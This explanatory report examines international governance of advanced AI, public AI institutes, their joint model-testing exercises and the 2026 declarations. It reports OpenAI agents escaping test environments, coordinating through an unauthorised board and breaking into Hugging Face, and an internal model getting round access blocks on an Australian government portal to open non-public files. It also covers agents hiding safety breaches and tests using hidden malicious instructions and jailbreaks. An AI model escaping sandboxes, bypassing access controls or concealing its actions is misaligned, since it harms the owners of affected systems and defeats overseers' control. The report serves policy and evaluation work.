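# Prospects for multilateral governance of advanced AI and the role of neutral public research institutes

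## Background: public AI institutes and the kinds of international agreement

Multilateral governance of advanced AI is the effort by governments to agree on rules for testing, reporting on and limiting advanced AI. Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them, including agents, which pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. As of early December 2026, no treaty obliges the United States or China, home to the leading developers, to require tests of a model before its release. Public AI institutes instead do much of the practical work between governments. These are government-funded bodies that research and test advanced AI, usually without power to regulate it.

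### Why one state cannot govern advanced AI alone

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI models, which people use nearly everywhere. UN News (2026) reported that over one billion people use conversational AI each week. Most governments can regulate how a model is used within their borders, for example by blocking a service or fining a local distributor, but they have no authority over the company that trained it and cannot inspect its laboratory.

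The states that do host the developers have a different problem, which is that models can spread beyond their control. A finished model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, and a thief who copies unpublished weights can run the model without the company's help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison covers only cyber skills, but it suggests that a country that restrained its own developers could expect models with similar skills to be available for download from abroad in about half a year. Kanishka Narayan, the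 UK's AI minister, made the same point, saying that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 illustrate the problem. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The other incident, on 18 June, happened outside testing. OpenAI's research team had set an internal model to look up public spending on medicines. The model met repeated blocks on an Australian government statistics portal, found a way around them, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Anthony Albanese gave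 this account in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and said investigators had found no sign of access to personal information. OpenAI notified his government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the incident, by emailing a public mailbox.

These events came as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. On 21 September the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, published a brief on the Hugging Face breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that the way developers now train agents can give them goals of their own, and that such agents may knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The brief defined loss of control as people no longer being able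 to dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system acting on its own, and warned that a local failure could spread across borders. Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both called there for incident reporting, which means telling authorities or other states when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Albanese repeated his call for global standards within days, after news that agents had also got into US government sites (The Queenslander's *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026)).

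The incidents do not explain all of this, since the General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025 and people in the industry were already calling for AI development to slow. But attention to AI has grown sharply. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of 194 national statements in the Assembly mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. Governments still disagreed about global governance. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* that the British foreign secretary promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20, which the UK chairs in 2027, while the White House science adviser opposed any new structure of global governance.

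### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Governments can write the same duty, such as testing a model before release, into instruments that differ greatly in how binding they are. Such a test is called an evaluation, and it examines in a structured way what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold.

The least binding kind of agreement is a memorandum between agencies. Agency heads or their ministers sign it, and it normally says that it creates no legal obligations. The example duty might read: "The two institutes intend to test selected models together before release, where the developer agrees, and to share their findings." Only the agencies have made a commitment, and the developer can still decline. If one agency stops cooperating, the other can complain or let the arrangement lapse. The British and American institutes signed such a memorandum in April 2024.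 Institutes also sign them with companies, as AISI has with Google DeepMind.

A political declaration is a text in which leaders or companies state commitments without creating legal duties. The clause might then read, "We affirm that developers should test advanced models before release." A declaration covers more countries than a memorandum and usually includes less, because every signatory has to accept the wording. A government that ignores it faces criticism, and a company may face awkward questions from investors or the press, but nobody can take either to court over it.

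Neither text defines what counts as a test, so one developer could spend an afternoon typing questions into a model, another could spend two months attacking its safeguards, and both could claim to have kept the promise. A technical standard, which is a published specification of how to do or measure something, can fill that gap. It would set out which tasks to run, how many attempts to allow, what help to give the model and how to record the results. Experts draft standards in committee, and in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization the national members vote on them, without heads of state signing anything. A company that departs from a standard can no longer claim to comply with it and may lose a certificate or a customer, but the standard is legally binding only when a statute or contract requires it.

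Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's test results or certificates. Governments sign the arrangement, and each names the laboratories it trusts. A clause for advanced AI would read: "A report from a laboratory approved by either party counts as a pre-release test in both." This spares a developer from repeating a test that both countries already require, but adds no duty to test. The EU and the United States have had such an agreement since 1998 for goods including telecommunications equipment. If a laboratory's work proves unreliable, the partner country can stop accepting its reports, and the manufacturer has to test again. Few jurisdictions require tests of advanced AI, so there is not yet much to recognise.

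The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main example of regional law. The European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted it, and it binds any company that offers a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. In a law of this kind, the example duty is binding on the provider: "The provider shall evaluate the model, including by attempting to defeat its safeguards, and shall document the results." The Act imposes a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. FLOP are the usual measure of compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. A provider that breaches the duty risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

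A binding agreement is a treaty or similar instrument that creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it. The duty falls on the state rather than the company. A clause might read, "Each party shall ensure that no developer in its territory releases a model above the threshold until an approved body has tested it." The threshold could be an amount of compute, as in the AI Act, or a capability threshold, a defined level of ability at which extra duties, such as testing or a halt, begin. Each party then has to pass and enforce its own law. When a state breaks a treaty, the others can demand that it stop, take proportionate countermeasures or, after a serious breach, suspend the treaty. They can go to an international court only if the state has accepted that court's jurisdiction. Much therefore depends on verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping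 an agreement. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding agreement.

The instruments above are ordered by legal force. Treaties come first because, unlike EU laws, they can bind the US and Chinese governments. Practical effect can differ from legal force, and an EU fine may change a company's conduct sooner than a treaty whose compliance nobody can verify. Stronger instruments also rely on weaker ones. For example, a treaty that requires testing still needs a standard to define the test.

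### What a public AI institute is

The UK founded the first of these institutes, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to its official page, its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has more than 100 technical staff, who evaluate models and develop safeguards.

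Unlike a regulator, AISI cannot order a company to act or penalise it for refusing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presented the institute's tests as a way to inform regulation that others would write. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. The minister's reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), described a body committed to scientific research.

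Standards bodies write specifications by consensus among many interested parties, whereas an institute produces measurements that may later support a specification. Narayan, for example, has promised AISI a significant role in shaping the shared understanding of technical standards. A university laboratory chooses its own questions and does not answer to a minister. An institute works on what its government needs to know, and it may have access to unreleased models and classified intelligence that academics rarely see.

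That closeness to government is useful at home but awkward abroad, where diplomats need a neutral institute. Neutrality here means producing findings that do not depend on the interests of a government, a company or a bloc, and being seen to do so. Public ownership does not guarantee it. AISI moved closer to the centre of power in July 2026, when the prime minister dissolved its host ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the whole government (Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026)).

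The table compares AISI with its main counterparts. The entries for bodies outside Britain describe each one as its government set it up between 2023 and 2025.

| Body | Host | Legal powers over developers | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cabinet Office | None | Evaluate advanced models; research safeguards |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute | Department of Commerce, within its standards agency, NIST | None; voluntary agreements with companies | Test models for national-security risks; support voluntary standards |
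| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information and evaluate models; the Commission can fine providers | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | Fund and conduct safety research |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | None | Write guidance on evaluation methods |
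| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University, with government funding | None | Research testing and safeguards |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | None | Evaluate risks; research safety policy and technology |
| France: INESIA | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | None | Coordinate existing state laboratories that evaluate AI |
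| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | None | Coordinate safety research at universities and other partners |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | No single ministry; a network of universities and state-linked institutes | None | Represent Chinese safety research abroad |

Two rows don't fit the definitions neatly. The EU AI Office is a regulator that also evaluates models, and Singapore's institute is part of a university. China's entry fits least well, because it is an association of existing bodies with no central testing staff comparable to Britain's. In December 2025, neither China nor India was listed among the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), through which the institutes compare methods. The Network had just changed its name from the International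 Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The institutes grew up alongside a series of summits.

- At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, among them the United States and China, joined the EU in a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments, and a group of governments agreed to link their institutes.
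- In Paris in February 2025, 60 nations, including France, China and India, endorsed a declaration on ethical, inclusive and transparent AI that the United States and the UK refused to sign (GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*).
- In New Delhi in February 2026, India hosted the first summit of the series in a developing country and gave most weight to access and economic development.

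### Six views of what should come next

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about what kind of international agreement to pursue, if any, and who should take part. Supporters of shared testing want public institutes to agree on how to measure advanced AI before governments negotiate limits on it. Advocates of a coalition want willing states to adopt common rules now and let others join later. Some want the United States and China to make narrow agreements on dangers that both governments recognise. Supporters of a universal process want every state, including those without an AI industry, to have a say through the United Nations. Treaty advocates want binding limits on the most dangerous development and an international agency to check compliance. Opponents of global governance would leave each state to make its own rules and cooperate where it chooses.

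## The case for shared testing first, led by public institutes

Supporters of shared testing point out that a promise to test a model means little until someone defines the test. An agreement between governments could collapse without a shared definition. If two states banned the release of models that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and their testers reached opposite verdicts on the same model, neither state could prove that the other had broken the ban. Supporters therefore want common measurements in place before governments set limits. They want public institutes to lead the work because engineers can compare results while diplomats are still arguing over who should govern AI.

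Scholars made the case within a year of the first institutes opening. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argued that the institutes have technical staff, a mandate to work abroad, the ability to bring a country's AI community together, and the standing of a government body. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, expected the institutes to contribute their work to existing standards organisations, and thought their expertise and money would improve standards and speed up their development. Fort also considered three tracks for participation: one for the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration, one that would include China, and one open to all. Fort thought the tracks could run side by side, with the institutes keeping them consistent.

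The institutes hold a milder version of the view. The AI Security Institute, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), wrote that agreement on methods should make evaluations easier to compare and so help governments and businesses decide whether to trust AI. It did not mention limits on development. Outside supporters hope governments will go further and move from common measurements to common limits.

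### From a memorandum to mutual recognition

Getting from a first conversation between two institutes to a legal effect takes about eight steps, and the UK and Canada have completed roughly half of them. They announced a partnership between their institutes in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026, on terms published in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

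1. The institutes sign a memorandum, which lets officials spend time on each other's problems and lists the subjects they will work on. Britain and Canada did this in 2024.

2. They open a channel for sensitive information. An account of how to make a model help with a nerve agent is dangerous in itself, so both sides need secure lines, staff with clearances and matching rules on secrecy. Britain and Canada already had these through Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and they intend to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Most pairs of countries have nothing comparable.

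3. They share tools and lend each other staff. Two teams that run the same software can send each other a test as a file and repeat it exactly. AISI had made its testing platform, Inspect, free for anyone to use by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. On staff exchanges, Britain and Canada have so far promised only to explore the idea.

4. They test a model together and compare results. The two governments are also only "exploring" coordinated evaluations of their own, although both have taken part in the Network's joint tests.

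5. They write guidance that others can follow. Britain and Canada have done this through the Network, and in October they added regular exchanges on evaluation methods.

6. They take the guidance to a standards body. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) the votes belong to national bodies such as the British Standards Institution and the Standards Council of Canada, so an institute's staff have to join a national committee, persuade it to propose a project and defend the text through several rounds of drafting. ISO standards usually take about three years. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops AI standards jointly with ISO, and CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of the two. Britain and Canada have agreed to develop "interoperable standards" and to look for priorities for international ones, but have named no document or committee.

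7. Regulators adopt the standard. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC for a standard and then give it legal weight, so that a company following it benefits from a presumption that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Elsewhere a legislature or regulator has to write the standard into its own rules. Britain and Canada made no commitment on this in October.

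8. The countries recognise each other's test results. The October text does contain the word "recognition". However, it refers to recognising "appropriate AI security practices", which is much vaguer than accepting a named laboratory's report.

Institutes can take the first five steps largely on their own authority. From the sixth step on, they depend on industry experts, legislators and regulators, who may have different priorities. Almost all the evidence that institutes can cooperate comes from the early steps, so it is weak evidence about the later ones.

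### The Network

Much of the joint work happens in the Network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK has coordinated it since December 2025. The Network has no legal powers, so it cannot inspect a company, order a member to run a test or enforce its guidance.

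The members dropped "safety" from the Network's name at the same time. The UK government said the change reflected a renewed focus on the science of measurement, in keeping with the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already removed the word from their own names, so a sceptic could see the change as a retreat from the Network's original purpose. Supporters can answer that a more technical mission has kept the United States in a multilateral body while the White House opposes new structures of global governance. The United States was still a member in July 2026, and the Network's guidance from that month builds on a draft by NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

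American involvement has been uneven. The US institute was one of three that led the first joint test, in 2024. It does not appear among the participants in the multilingual test of early 2025, and it took no part in the third exercise in July 2025, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Technical cooperation has continued despite political disagreement, but with less involvement from the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

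Members meeting in San Diego in late 2025 agreed on eight points, which the AI Security Institute summarised in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are basic scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, report how uncertain the result is and describe the method well enough for others to repeat it. Members left five questions open, including how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, rather than just the model inside it, and how much to publish when a method could help someone misuse a model. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as biological or cyber test sets. A government that has to act on another's findings will want to see this withheld material, which is one reason the secure channel comes so early on the path.

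### What the joint tests found

The Network has published three joint tests, designed to compare methods rather than rate models. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores, shown here out of 100.

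| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Why the scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | Software read answers differently and cut off reasoning at different lengths |
| School mathematics, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | Small differences remained |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | The US team put more work into its prompts |

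A technical fault caused the gap in mathematics scores. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two had even used the same examples. The teams found the fault only by exchanging code and reading each other's transcripts. After they fixed it, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

The reading gap could not be fixed this way, because nobody had made a mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had refined its instructions for this test, while the other two teams had given basic instructions. If a law had set a capability threshold at 80, the American team would have placed the model above it and the others would have placed it below. This small exercise with an easy test is probably the best evidence that governments need common methods before they write thresholds based on test scores.

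In the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore's institute tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A third model judged each answer, and people fluent in the language then checked its judgements.

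The human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. One exception was privacy, where the English answers were worse than those in the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

The AI judge was less reliable than the averages suggest. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin. Most often, a model had opened with a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge gave it credit for the warning. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named person would work for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair should be in and suggested consulting a lawyer, which the judge accepted but the human reviewer did not.

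Some disagreements came from differences in law. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's poetry no longer tested for a copyright violation, because the copyright had expired in Canada. Countries that agree on a testing method may therefore still need different standards for grading the responses.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents and was the largest the members had run. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports its two strands. In the strand that Singapore led, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. On average, one agent passed about 46%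 of the time and the other about 23%.

Those figures look alarming partly because they count incompetence as well as danger. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by being unable to work the tools, and about 30% of the harmless English tasks failed in execution. Canada's team found that hidden malicious instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, apparently because the agents struggled to carry out any instructions in Farsi. A regulator who relied on the raw score would have mistaken that weakness for safety. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

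The AI judges did worse here than in the conversational test. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement with human reviewers of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other.

In the strand that Britain led, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two open-weight models 119 hacking puzzles from two public sets, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Success rates depended far more on the puzzle set than on the wording of the prompt or the removal of a tool. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), brought almost no extra successes. The teams also found faults in the tests. One puzzle's instructions were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four attempts in ten to fail. Signs of a faulty test environment appeared in 13% of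 one model's failures and 40% of the other's, so the exercise may have understated what both could do.

The write-up by Seah and colleagues contains an error. The detailed analysis shows that model E did worse as the teams raised its "temperature", a setting that makes output more random, while model F hardly changed. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and the AI Security Institute repeated the swapped version in its summary. The error does little harm in a study of methods, but it would matter a good deal in a report used to decide whether a company could release a model.

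The members did not contribute on equal terms. Adan and colleagues coded each institute's part in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments. Canada, a much richer country, also has no documented model runs in any of the exercises, so national income does not fully explain the difference. The published records do not show whether the two countries chose these roles. In the agent test, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India, where most speakers of the first two live, is not a member, and Kenya had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one strand. This matters for shared testing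 because a government has more reason to trust a result that its own staff can reproduce.

They also found no published exercise after July 2025. That gap of more than a year is long given how much agents have improved since.

### The guidance of July 2026

The Network (NAAIMES) published its first written guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), when members met in Seoul that July. The guidance is for outside evaluators who test models for governments or businesses. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. Several of its recommendations address problems that the joint tests exposed.

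- Evaluators should define what they want to measure before choosing a test, and check that the test is neither too easy nor already in the model's training data.
- They should keep the questions they use to refine prompts apart from those that produce the final score. As a starting point, the guidance suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the total for refinement and 20–30% for the final score. An evaluator can then work as hard on prompts as the Americans did in 2024 without simply fitting them to the exam.
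- They should record the model version, the company serving it, every setting and whether safeguards were on, and keep complete logs. Records of this kind allowed the three institutes to trace the mathematics gap.
- They should check an AI judge against human judgements on a representative sample.
- They should report the uncertainty in each result, look for models that cheat, for example by finding the answers online, and note any sign that a model has recognised the test as a test.

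This advice is sound, and a laboratory that followed it would produce results that others could check. However, it does not cover tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. These tests bear most directly on events like the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents. The guidance also leaves out how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same number and still disagree about whether it is worrying. The members plan to cover agents next.

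Guidance can sometimes reach a regulator without passing through a standards body. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) already presents the guidance as help for organisations that assess models for governments. In Europe, companies can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. As NAAIMES notes, the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both inside and outside the test setting. A developer who kept the records that the Network recommends would already have much of the evidence. This route could save years, but it works only where a law already requires the tests.

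### Advice to governments

Institutes also explain to governments what the evidence means. AISI provides the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI that gives negotiators a common account of the science. Yoshua Bengio leads the writing. The institute published an interim version in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. AISI staff organise the work, and independent experts decide what goes into the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

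AISI's advice to its own government can be much blunter. On 29 November 2026 its directors sent the prime minister a four-page warning, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that nobody knows how to make sure a model always does what its developers intend, and that no reliable evidence shows present techniques would keep more capable systems safe (reported in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). They also described how much of the work of building AI is already done by AI. OpenAI had valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

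The letter became public within a day, at Burnham's request. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, announced a cabinet committee on the subject and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of AI companies that weekend, so the letter was not the only influence on him. Still, the episode suggests that an institute with no legal powers can help put a subject at the top of a government's agenda.

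In the same announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham said he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to help other countries ensure that frontier models are safe. This could be worth more than a seat on a standards committee to a country with no testing staff of its own. But Downing Street gave no terms. It did not say which countries could ask or who would pay, and it did not promise that developers would let AISI share what it learned about their models.

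AISI is also due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. As of 30 November it had not published them, and the government had given neither a title nor a list of subjects. The government described them as material "for discussion". Such a text would be a British proposal, and a standards body or a group of governments would still need to make it an international standard.

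### Is measuring the same as governing?

Critics object that none of this restrains anyone, since a developer can still release a model that an institute has found dangerous. Even *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an opinion article from the Center for European Policy Analysis that recommends AISI as the best place for an independent appraisal, accepts that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments.

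Supporters reply that findings can change what companies do. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before the model's release in 2025. This improved safety without any law, but it depended on a company that let the institute in and wanted to fix the problems. It is weak evidence of how a company would respond if the only remedy were to delay a profitable model by six months.

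A second objection is that governments need common tests for only some kinds of limit. They need them before they can agree on a capability threshold, as the 2024 reading scores show. But the EU's compute threshold does not depend on any test of the model, and a duty to report serious incidents requires a definition of an incident but no benchmark. Governments could negotiate such rules now, while the institutes work on the harder measurements. The argument for testing first therefore applies only to capability thresholds, which are still important because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

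Every government may also build its own system. Japan leads a G7 project on AI safety, the EU has its Act, the United States has a classified benchmarking process, and the UN has its panel. CEPA warns that companies could face overlapping and conflicting tests. This strengthens the case for a common method, but not necessarily for putting a single institute in charge. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that he doubted any one outside evaluator could set global standards.

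Nuclear testing offers a precedent for starting with technical cooperation. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of seismologists, including Americans and Soviets, to work out how countries could detect underground explosions together. The group ran its first large joint trial in 1984, a decade before formal negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began. By the time governments were ready to negotiate, the scientists had designed much of the monitoring system, and the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in 1996. Technical cooperation can survive a cold war and make a later agreement possible. But it could not create the political will to complete the agreement, and the treaty has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

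There may not be twenty years to prepare for advanced AI. The Network took 20 months to go from its first joint test to guidance on the simplest kind of evaluation. If ISO then took its usual three years, a standard based on that guidance would arrive in the second half of 2029, and one for agents later still. Yet AISI's directors are warning that AI development may soon need very little human involvement. If they are right, the institutes will have to rely on regulators and governments using their guidance before formal standards exist.

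## The case for a coalition of willing states

Supporters of a coalition want the countries that favour rules for advanced AI to adopt them now, and to use their markets, skilled people and international standing to get other countries to join. Like the AISI directors who wrote to the British prime minister, they worry about delay. Formal standards could arrive years too late, and a negotiation among all states would give the most reluctant government a veto. Twenty governments that already agree can start without waiting for formal standards or a global agreement.

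The idea spread quickly among heads of government in September 2026. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney an invitation to join, and Carney agreed within ten minutes. Støre said that some leaders had to step forward and take responsibility, and that the message he heard from the American president was that only beating China mattered.

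### Three initiatives in ten weeks

Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched the first initiative on 21 September. They made three requests in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

1. They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
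2. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. They asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

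The first request is the most demanding, but no company signed the Call, and a company cannot make testing mandatory for its rivals. The governments that signed could make testing mandatory through domestic law, but they did not promise to. The third request leaves open whether the new institution would carry out inspections itself or only help states check each other. Stubb was a little more specific in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), describing international bodies able to set standards and monitor their verification.

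France had stayed out of the earlier Call, but on 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people took part, many by video. Six states, ten companies and four civil-society organisations signed, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research group. This time the developers made promises of their own. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) sets out commitments under three headings.

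The first is a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository that could hold testing protocols and risk assessments. They named the Network as one body that could make results easier to compare.

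Under the second heading, responsibility, developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". Governments recognised the need for laws that settle who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

Under the third heading, the signatories committed to sharing information and building early-warning systems for serious incidents. They saw value in agreeing on how to classify incidents, but promised only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Governments also committed to giving whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns without retaliation.

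The shutdown promise is probably the most useful of these, because the trouble in the summer of 2026 came from models that OpenAI was testing or using internally. The promise on outside testing is weaker than the Call's request. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves them much discretion. All the signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this requires depends on each country's standards, and it requires very little where there are none.

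Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks teeth. Stanciuc also notes that the signatories had set no shared risk limits. The Call's text supports the criticism, since it contains no capability threshold at which a developer must stop, no deadline and no penalty. A defender could answer that political declarations never have penalties, and that a company's public promise gives regulators, journalists and its own staff something to hold it to. But these groups would need to know what counts as breaking the promise, which is hard to say for most of the Paris commitments.

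Governments also published different versions of the text. In the French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agreed on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", and the Dutch version has the same wording. The Canadian version, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves out verification. Canada seems to have posted its text about an hour before France did, so it may have used an earlier draft, although officials edited its page that evening without adding the word.

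The difference has little practical effect, because the sentence describes a consensus and the commitments that follow contain no procedure for one state to check another. It would matter more if the signatories tried to make the declaration binding. One government could then argue that all the signatories had accepted the need for verification, and another could cite a text in which they had not.

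The third initiative, the Manchester Compact that Burnham hopes to agree through the G20 in 2027, is still a plan. The Prime Minister's Office listed its four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
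- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Each of these aims needs a rule to put it into effect. The third, for example, does not specify who chooses the experts or what happens when a developer refuses them access.

| Initiative | Signatories | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | At launch, leaders or ministers of Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission | On 22 September: the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India |
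| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | At signing, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, with Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia | On 10 November: the United States, China, Google and Meta |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | None yet | None yet |

The counts changed within days. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) already counted 21 countries for the Call the day after its launch. The Dutch list for the Paris Call, dated 10 November, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but dropped Sakana AI, a Japanese company, without explanation.

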